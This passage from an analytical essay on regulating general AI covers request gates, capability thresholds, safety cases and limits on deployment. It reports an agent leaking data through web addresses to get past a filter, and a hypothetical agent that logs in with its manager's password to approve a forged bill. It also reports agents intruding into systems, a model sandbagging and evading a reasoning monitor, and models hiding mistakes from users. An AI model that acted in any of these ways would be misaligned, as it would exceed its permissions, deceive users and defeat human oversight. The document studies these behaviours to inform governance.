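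His own remedy is to check requests instead of programs. The agent can run any computation but has no direct access to the bank. It can only submit a structured request, such as "pay £4,000 to supplier 17", to a separate program that acts as a gate. The gate checks whether supplier 17 is on the approved list and whether £4,000 is within the limit, then pays or refuses. The gate doesn't have to predict anything about the agent, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the check.

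McCann prefers this to a separate monitor. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each action, the chance that it misses at least one is 63% after 100 actions and more than 99.9% after 1,000. Real agents tend to use the same few tools repeatedly, so their actions aren't independent, and most missed actions would be harmless. Still, a small miss rate matters much more for an agent that takes thousands of steps than for a chatbot that gives one answer.

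A gate applies a rule to every action, but McCann admits that it can't ensure the rule is good. He describes an agent that can query a database and browse the web. Because a filter checks its emails for private information, the agent puts the information in a web address and sends it out through the browser instead. A gate would examine the request to visit that address. To block it, the gate would have to detect that an odd string of letters contained private data, which is the kind of judgment the design was supposed to avoid, or else permit visits only to a short list of trusted sites. Similarly, the invoice agent's gate can confirm that supplier 17 is on the list, but not that the supplier delivered the goods. McCann also acknowledges that developers would have to rebuild most existing agent systems to work this way.

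The theorem is a reason to write requirements that regulate what an agent can reach and which requests a gate will accept, rather than to give up on writing them.

### Whether AGI escapes risk-based rules

Doker makes a legal version of the sceptical argument. She says present rules treat AI as a product and rely on fixed risk categories, domains of use and intended purposes, all of which AGI would make obsolete. She thinks the EU has already made a decision with lasting effects by leaving AGI out of the AI Act.

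Doker is right about part of the Act. Its list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, depends heavily on what a system is for, so a general assistant that a manager uses to rank job applicants doesn't fit it well. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't depend on an intended purpose. Doker quotes the Act's definition of these models and notes that it closely resembles definitions of AGI, which weakens her complaint that the Act ignores AGI.

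Risk-based regulation can also work without a list of uses. It only needs to impose heavier duties where the risk is greater, and a regulator can judge risk by what a system can do and what it has access to. The EU can already do this when it designates a model as posing a systemic risk.

Doker's doubts about shutdown are more serious. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, including a way to stop them, and she thinks it optimistic to expect this to work against an AGI that resists. A stop button that works only if the agent cooperates gives little protection. The bank can cancel the agent's login without its cooperation, but a sufficiently able agent might find another way in, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident got into systems they had no permission to use. A shutdown requirement can therefore be clear and easy to inspect but still give less protection as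 systems become more capable.

Doker also calls AGI a "wicked problem". Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced this term in a 1973 paper on social planning, for problems that have no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can call them solved. Solutions to a wicked problem can be better or worse but never simply correct, and undoing an attempt has consequences of its own. A "tame" problem can be stated clearly, and experts can check its solution. Doker finds that AGI has all ten characteristics that Rittel and Webber list for wicked problems.

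Much of this is persuasive as a description of the politics. People disagree about whose values an AGI should follow, and a regulator can't test a policy's long-term effects before adopting it. But "wicked problem" isn't a label specific to AGI. Doker cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who thinks all new technologies pose wicked problems, and the term originally applied to matters such as city planning. Nobody has solved the problem of how a city should develop, but cities still have fire codes, and an inspector can measure the width of a staircase. Similarly, checking whether an agent records every payment is a tame problem, even though AGI's place in society may be a wicked one.

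Doker doesn't draw the sceptic's conclusion. She writes that imperfect strategies are inevitable and that regulators who wait for a complete framework will fail. She recommends trial schemes, oversight and rules that regulators keep revising. This is sensible, but a developer can't comply with a general commitment to adapt, so the rules must always include something definite for the developer to do.

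### Three ways to write a requirement

The sceptical argument rests on the assumption that a requirement must state how well a system performs, but regulators have other choices. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, distinguishes three types of regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. The regulator can prescribe an action, which they call technology-based regulation, set a performance level for the result, or require a management process in which the firm plans how to control its own risks.

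| Requirement | Stage | In a meat plant | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an action | While the firm acts | Cook each batch at a stated temperature for a stated time | Get the finance manager's approval for every bill above £5,000 |
| Set a performance level | The result | Keep contaminated samples below a stated share | Make serious errors on fewer than one bill in 1,000 |
| Require a management process | Planning | Find the points where contamination could occur and control each one | Find the ways in which payments could go wrong, control them and record failures |

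The sceptical argument applies fully only to performance levels. They remain useful for a system with a narrow job, because testers can collect a representative sample of its tasks. For a general system, a performance level gives little assurance beyond the tasks tested.

A regulator can prescribe an action for a general system without listing its tasks, by attaching the action to a tool or an event. The rule about bills above £5,000 applies whether the agent is paying for paper clips or a lorry, and an inspector can check compliance from the records. But the regulator has to know in advance which action will help. For example, an agent could obey this rule and still pay a thousand forged bills of £4,999 each.

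Coglianese and Lazer recommend management processes where firms differ too much for one set of instructions and where the regulator can't easily measure the results. Meat inspection in the United States came to meet the second condition. Government inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that detects microbes poorly. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry firms to analyse their own hazards. Each firm must trace its production from start to finish, identify the points where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each. It must then monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors needn't approve the plan beforehand, but they can review it, take their own samples and penalise a firm whose plan is inadequate or whose meat is contaminated.

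American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent chemical disasters after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Their 1992 rule applies to businesses as different as drug manufacturers and wastewater plants, so a single list of equipment would not have suited them all. Instead, each firm must work out what could go wrong in its own processes, write operating procedures, certify them every year and undergo an audit every three years.

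Companies use general AI systems in even more varied ways, and regulators have at least as much trouble measuring the results. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, therefore recommend a management-based approach to AI. They think it unrealistic to expect fixed barriers, like guardrails on a road, to work for AI. They compare their approach to a leash, which lets a dog go to new places while somebody keeps hold of it.

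A management process avoids premise 2 because the firm must keep looking for new uses and dangers after the product is on sale. It doesn't refute premise 4, since a firm can follow its plan carefully and still miss the case that causes the harm. It also makes inspection harder because, as *Management-Based Regulation* points out, people can disagree about what good management is. The company with the invoice agent could list forged bills as a hazard, name a weekly check of the total as its control, and keep perfect records of those checks. The inspector would need to know enough about invoice fraud to see that checking the weekly total wouldn't reveal forged bills.

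## Requirements triggered by dangerous abilities

Nobody can list everything a general system might do, but it is much easier to list a few things it must not help anyone do, such as make a biological weapon. A rule can then target dangerous abilities instead of general competence by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a dangerous ability at which specified safeguards are required.

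AI companies wrote the most detailed thresholds. Anthropic published the first policy with such thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the EU drew on these policies when they made their own rules.

### From a path to harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if tests can measure it and there is a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

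Three areas currently meet these criteria, and OpenAI sets two thresholds in each. In the table, a "hardened" system is one whose owners have added protection against attack.

| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a biological threat without people |
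| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

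No test can measure directly whether a model meets one of these descriptions, so OpenAI needs indicators. For "High" in cybersecurity, it studied past attacks that had done severe harm and found that each one required three skills. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it then matched each skill with a test:

- **Finding advanced flaws:** professional-level hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges.
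- **Automating an attack from start to finish:** Cyber Range, in which the model attacks an imitation computer network.
- **Working consistently:** CVE-Bench, in which the model must reliably find and exploit real flaws in web applications.

Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the dangerous ability. In biology, some of these thresholds come from the scores of experts who took the same test.

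OpenAI adds a safety margin because a test can miss an ability. It uses the best settings and harness it has, tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound. If it tests a version that does refuse, it counts each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, below the threshold of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, above the threshold.

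The last step is to apply safeguards. If a model is rated "High" in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. If the "High" rating is in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even if OpenAI never releases it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

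The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A third threshold covers systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A fourth covers the automation of research in fields such as weapons and AI itself. Anthropic would consider this last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

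Anthropic doesn't fix the tests in advance, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, using whatever evidence is relevant. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Anthropic admits that people may disagree about what makes such an argument good. OpenAI's fixed scores are easier to check but soon become outdated. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its hacking puzzles because they were too easy for the latest models.

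### How OpenAI classified Astra

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity.

OpenAI first applied the "High" rating on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out because the model was the first to pass all three tests. OpenAI says passing all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the threshold. None of the tests involved a well-defended target, and the simulated network was tidier than a real one, which made the best route of attack easier to find.

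The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more dangerous than GPT-5.2-Codex was weak. It did no better on the hacking puzzles. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough to be "High". Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found the two models similar. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't complete any of the long attack scenarios, and describes the "High" rating as "a conservative deployment posture". A month later, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

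OpenAI faced the same kind of decision at the higher level with Astra, an unreleased model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was "Critical". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped one kind of training on models meant for release, for two weeks. It gave the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

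On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but this was weak evidence because it had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

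The best evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. Experts supervised the attacks for safety but gave no hints. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

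These results prove that Astra can do something dangerous, but not quite that it meets the definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra succeeded against two, a browser and an operating system. Irregular tested Astra independently and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, because two difficult successes suggest that others are possible, but someone who read "many" strictly could have decided otherwise.

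OpenAI released Astra two days later and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a more specialised model got the same rating in November, and OpenAI released it to selected customers. The company said this model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

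The framework required OpenAI to stop developing a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical". But it worked out many of the safeguards in the weeks when it already suspected that Astra was "Critical", and continued the work on Astra that met its new rules. Slowing down was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI itself decided when it could start again.

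### When an ability can be neither proved nor excluded

OpenAI twice had to decide on safeguards without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability. Both times, its policy was to apply them unless it could rule the ability out.

It can be sensible for a developer to add safeguards before it has proof that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent any attack. Suppose also that releasing a model with the ability but without safeguards carries a 10% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage. The expected loss from that release is $20 billion, so the safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that the model has the ability is above 5%.

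Precaution also affects people who mean no harm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. If dangerous abilities can't be ruled out in any new model, every new model gets the same label. The important question is then how well the safeguards work, which is easier to test. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A regulator could require a minimum score on such a test, though attackers would keep inventing new tricks.

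The safety margin is only reliable if the model performs as well as it can, or at least if testers can tell when it doesn't. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag. A low score from such a model is therefore weak grounds for withdrawing a safeguard.

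### A direct test in a laboratory

The "High" threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps a novice, and the most direct way to measure that is to put novices in a laboratory. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

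Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial couldn't have reliably detected even a doubling of the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, by the usual statistical standard, would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

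It is still a useful check on cheaper tests. OpenAI also uses written questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, and every model in its February comparison scored higher than the typical expert on them. But a model that can explain why a cell culture died may not be able to help a beginner keep the next one alive.

The trial also shows how quickly direct tests become outdated. A written test can be run again on every new model, but a laboratory trial needs space, materials and supervision for everyone who takes part. The models were more than half a year old when Hong and colleagues published their results, and Astra appeared seven months later, so the trial can't show how much Astra would help a novice. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies may change its mind.

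### Harms that are not on the list

A list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers its authors thought of. OpenAI tracks an ability only if somebody can describe the route to harm and measure the ability, so it can leave out something serious that nobody yet understands. In the 2025 version of its list, OpenAI also dropped persuasion, because the risks didn't fit its criteria, and began tracking nuclear weapons less closely, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

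OpenAI's partial answer is a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track. It includes nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, acting for long periods without direction, and surviving and spreading without human help. Another answer is that an unforeseen disaster may still depend on a listed ability. Anthropic gives this as a reason for closely watching automated AI research, which could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

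The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a different gap. Hacking was on OpenAI's list, and the company already had rules for models rated "High", but it admits that it wasn't monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI later built a test of propensity, with tempting targets the model wasn't supposed to touch. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

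Astra's result is encouraging, but the company warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise a test. Developers can use capability thresholds to decide when to worry about propensity, but the thresholds don't measure it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reflects this. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

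### Whether one general score would do

If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, a regulator might not need a list of dangerous abilities. It could set one threshold on a general score, much as Hassabis's benchmark-based category would, and apply every safeguard to any model above it.

In people, psychologists call this pattern a general factor, because one number predicts a good deal about all of a person's test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found a strong general factor, and larger models tended to have more of it. But a year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the results better than one.

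Even a strong general factor may be of limited use here. When researchers compare hundreds of models, small ones do badly on nearly everything and large ones do well, which alone produces a strong correlation between abilities. A regulator cares about differences among the best models, which are much closer together in general ability. A general score that correlated at 0.9 with hacking ability would still leave 19% of the variation in that ability unexplained.

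Astra's results suggest that the leftover part can matter. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests reported by OpenAI. The first three rows test hacking and related skills, and the rest test the biological design skills that OpenAI uses as indicators for "Critical". Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into 22 pieces of software | 1 | 10 |
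| Irregular's 226 hacking challenges | 34 | 86 |
| Working out how a program operates without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of changes to a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Picking out the one protein in five that binds to a target | 7.6% | 0% |

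Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity but stayed below every "Critical" indicator in biology. It also stayed below "High" in AI self-improvement, although it improved on several of those tests. Any sensible general score would have risen from Sol to Astra without showing which safeguards had become necessary.

This comparison covers only two models from one company, so it can't settle whether abilities usually rise together. Some of the biology tests may also be poor measures. OpenAI is retiring the one on protein binding, partly because some versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software that only one answer was right. Testers at SecureBio, an outside non-profit, saw Astra make progress on other biological tasks, including protein design.

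The evidence supports using a general score as a first filter, like a low compute threshold, before testers examine each dangerous ability separately. A sudden jump in the score would also give testers a reason to look for new abilities, and they might find a danger that isn't on anyone's list. One part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is already similar, since it depends on how fast AI improves overall.

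### Who sets the thresholds

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. When Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, it repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". An earlier version applied this commitment to releases by allowing Anthropic to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards were already in place.

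Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry list on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It still promises to follow the industry list in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

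The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that its rivals also create. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The old pledge was most valuable when keeping it would have been expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to revise it. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, though OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

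GovAI defends Anthropic's change on balance, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. It says the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. Some later revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic, the April 2026 version gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve the reviewers of its risk reports. But Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, and outsiders can hardly hold it to a standard that changes so often.

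Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether their arguments are good enough. That would require legal duties and audits. A legislature could copy OpenAI's definition of "Critical" into a statute almost word for word, but it would have to appoint someone other than OpenAI to decide whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems.

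## Duties on developers, limits on deployment and standards of conduct

A list of dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus, would not cover an AI agent that pays invoices, even though such an agent can lose a company's money. Suppose a forged bill for £8,000 arrives while the finance manager is on holiday. The agent needs her approval for anything above £5,000, so it emails her and gets an automatic reply asking people to use their judgment on urgent matters. The agent then finds her password in an old message, logs in as her, approves the bill and pays it.

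People could recognise what went wrong without having foreseen this task. A legislature could have tried to prevent the payment by regulating the model's developer, by limiting what the company let the agent access, or by setting a standard for the agent's conduct. It could also hold someone financially liable afterwards.

### What the law requires of developers

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The method is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers needn't sign the Code, but those that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety sets out a cycle:

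1. The developer looks for systemic risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. It compares the result with limits that it set beforehand, leaving a margin for error.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds the model back.
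5. It sends a report to the Commission's AI Office and keeps watching for new risks after release.

This is a management process like the one in American meat plants, where the firm writes the plan and officials judge it.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models its own staff use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

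| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

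A developer can use one process to comply with more than one of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's. It also applies to some models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the danger is that a model will get round human oversight.

In the case of the forged bill, these duties fall on the developer of the underlying model. A careful developer testing for loss of control might check whether its model uses passwords nobody gave it, and the AI Office could ask to see the results. But the laws are meant for much larger harms. California law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If copies of the agent did the same thing at 200,000 companies, the losses would come to £1.6 billion, but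 lawyers could still dispute whether that was a single incident.

Reports of smaller incidents depend on the developer's goodwill. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes six cases that OpenAI published in September, including models that hid mistakes from users and models that left instructions for their successors. OpenAI had earlier chosen not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, because it didn't consider the takeover a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases, such as an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had made them public. The six reports are useful to researchers, but OpenAI warns that they aren't a complete list and don't show how often such incidents happen.

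There has been hardly any enforcement yet. California has been able to seek penalties only since January 2026 and the Commission only since August, so the courts have had little chance to decide how good a risk assessment has to be.

The main objection to all these duties is that a developer can produce the documents without making anything safer. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports an analysis by researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a composite developer based on disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no publicly named person or team responsible for the risk assessments and summaries that SB 53 requires. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but no named role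 could withdraw that approval. The companies may well have assigned these jobs without announcing it, but an outsider can't tell.

A published promise gives officials something to enforce. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been harmed. This works only as well as the framework, since a developer that promises little can easily comply. Auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but they can correct a weak one only if the law also lets them judge its content.

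### Safety cases

A safety case demands more of a developer than a framework does, because the developer must argue that a particular system is safe enough as well as describe what it will do about risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system's risk is acceptable, both when they develop it and when they deploy it.

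A safety case for the invoice agent might begin with the claim that it can't send more than £20,000 a month to anyone who isn't an approved supplier. The supporting argument would have three steps:

- The agent can reach the bank only through a separate program that checks each payment.
- That program refuses payments that would break the limit.
- The agent can't change the limit or the list of approved suppliers.

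Each step needs evidence, such as the bank's settings and the results of attempts to get past the program. The claim is about the bank account, so the argument doesn't mention any of the agent's tasks. A reviewer can also use the argument to decide what to check. If the finance manager can change the list, the third step fails as soon as the agent can log in as her. Asking where she kept her password would have revealed this problem before the forger found it.

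In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI wants the documents to become full safety cases eventually, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, which makes safety harder to establish than it is for an aircraft.

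The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes safeguards for training. Developers should penalise models that cheat during training, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits at which work stops. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which training takes place. They should also store records where nobody can alter them, and use a monitor that can automatically pause a run and alert a member of staff.

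These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't reveal anything about the finance manager's mailbox. By November, however, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's conduct, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on the model's conduct once the model has access to real systems.

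A safety case can also go out of date in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. A safety case based on those tests would have looked sound when it was signed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring access to a limited group.

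Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and concluded that a competent one would probably have prevented the disaster. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

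The best protection against a flawed safety case is a reviewer whose job is to find the flaw. Such reviewers are still scarce in AI. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, AI companies were still doing much of the testing of their own models in November 2026. A statute that required safety cases would do more good if it also gave an outside reviewer the right to see the evidence and reject the argument.

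### Regulating the company

Bank supervisors check whether a bank has enough capital, competent managers and a working system for controlling risk, rather than approving each loan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends a similar approach for AI and suggests deciding which companies to cover by how much they spend on AI research and development.

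One advantage of supervising developers is that the supervisor needn't decide where one model ends and the next begins, which is awkward when developers update their models constantly. Supervision also covers security, internal use and the treatment of staff who raise concerns. After the forged bill, a supervisor might ask the developer how many customers had reported agents using other people's passwords, who read those reports, and who had the power to withdraw the model. The supervisor wouldn't learn how the invoice company had set up its mailbox, because that company isn't an AI developer.

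David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that specific rules and new laws weren't enough without a change of culture. The blogger thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and adds that a company determined to game a rule will always manage it.

An inspector can't measure culture directly, but she can look for evidence of it, such as whether anyone has ever delayed a release over a safety concern and how long staff wait for an answer when they raise one. She can also insist that the developer name the people responsible. Since 2016, British banks have had to identify the senior manager responsible for each main part of their business, and the same duty on AI developers would close the gap that the researchers from Oxford and SaferAI found. Regulators would then know whom to question, and managers who expect those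 questions would have a reason to prepare for them, even if being named doesn't make them careful.

### Limits at the point of use

The company that used the invoice agent could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the developer. It could have given the agent a login that prepares payments but can't approve them, kept it out of the manager's mailbox and capped its daily total. The company's own staff or its auditor could check each of these limits in an afternoon. The limits still wouldn't stop a small forged bill in the name of an approved supplier.

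Existing sector rules often have a similar effect without mentioning AI. In Britain and the EU, a bank must normally ask for two independent proofs of identity before it makes an online payment, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. That rule would probably have stopped the agent, which had only the password. Sector rules are weakest where no sector regulator is responsible, as with dormant wikis.

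Human approval is harder to get right. According to Help Net Security, an AI agent that submits code for review also submits its own account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept it. The finance manager would face the same problem if the agent's request included a claim that the bill matched an order, so she would need to see the order itself.

The timing of review also matters. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but reviews it about 30 minutes later. That delay may be acceptable for code that nobody has used yet. But an agent that made a payment every ten seconds would have made 180 by then, and some of the money would be gone.

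Few governments have written rules specifically for agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found only one formal framework, which Singapore released in January 2026. Singapore acknowledges in the framework that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The guidance is voluntary and advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval.

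Such limits can require approval only when the possible loss is large, which addresses the usual complaint that they remove the reason for having an agent. If the finance manager has to approve all 1,000 bills a month at three minutes each, she spends 50 hours on them and might as well do the job herself. But if 40 of the bills are above £5,000 and together make up 70% of the money, she can protect most of it in two hours by checking only those. This works for payments because the harm is concentrated in a few actions that are easy to recognise. It works less well for leaks of private information, where any one of 10,000 harmless-looking messages might contain the leak.

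### Aguirre's three properties

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to base limits on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He treats AGI as *autonomous* general intelligence and argues that the greatest danger comes from systems with high levels of all three. A system that lacks one of them can be a powerful tool. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be better than any scientist at that task, but it can't do anything else and doesn't act on its own.

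His proposed controls become stricter as the properties accumulate:

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
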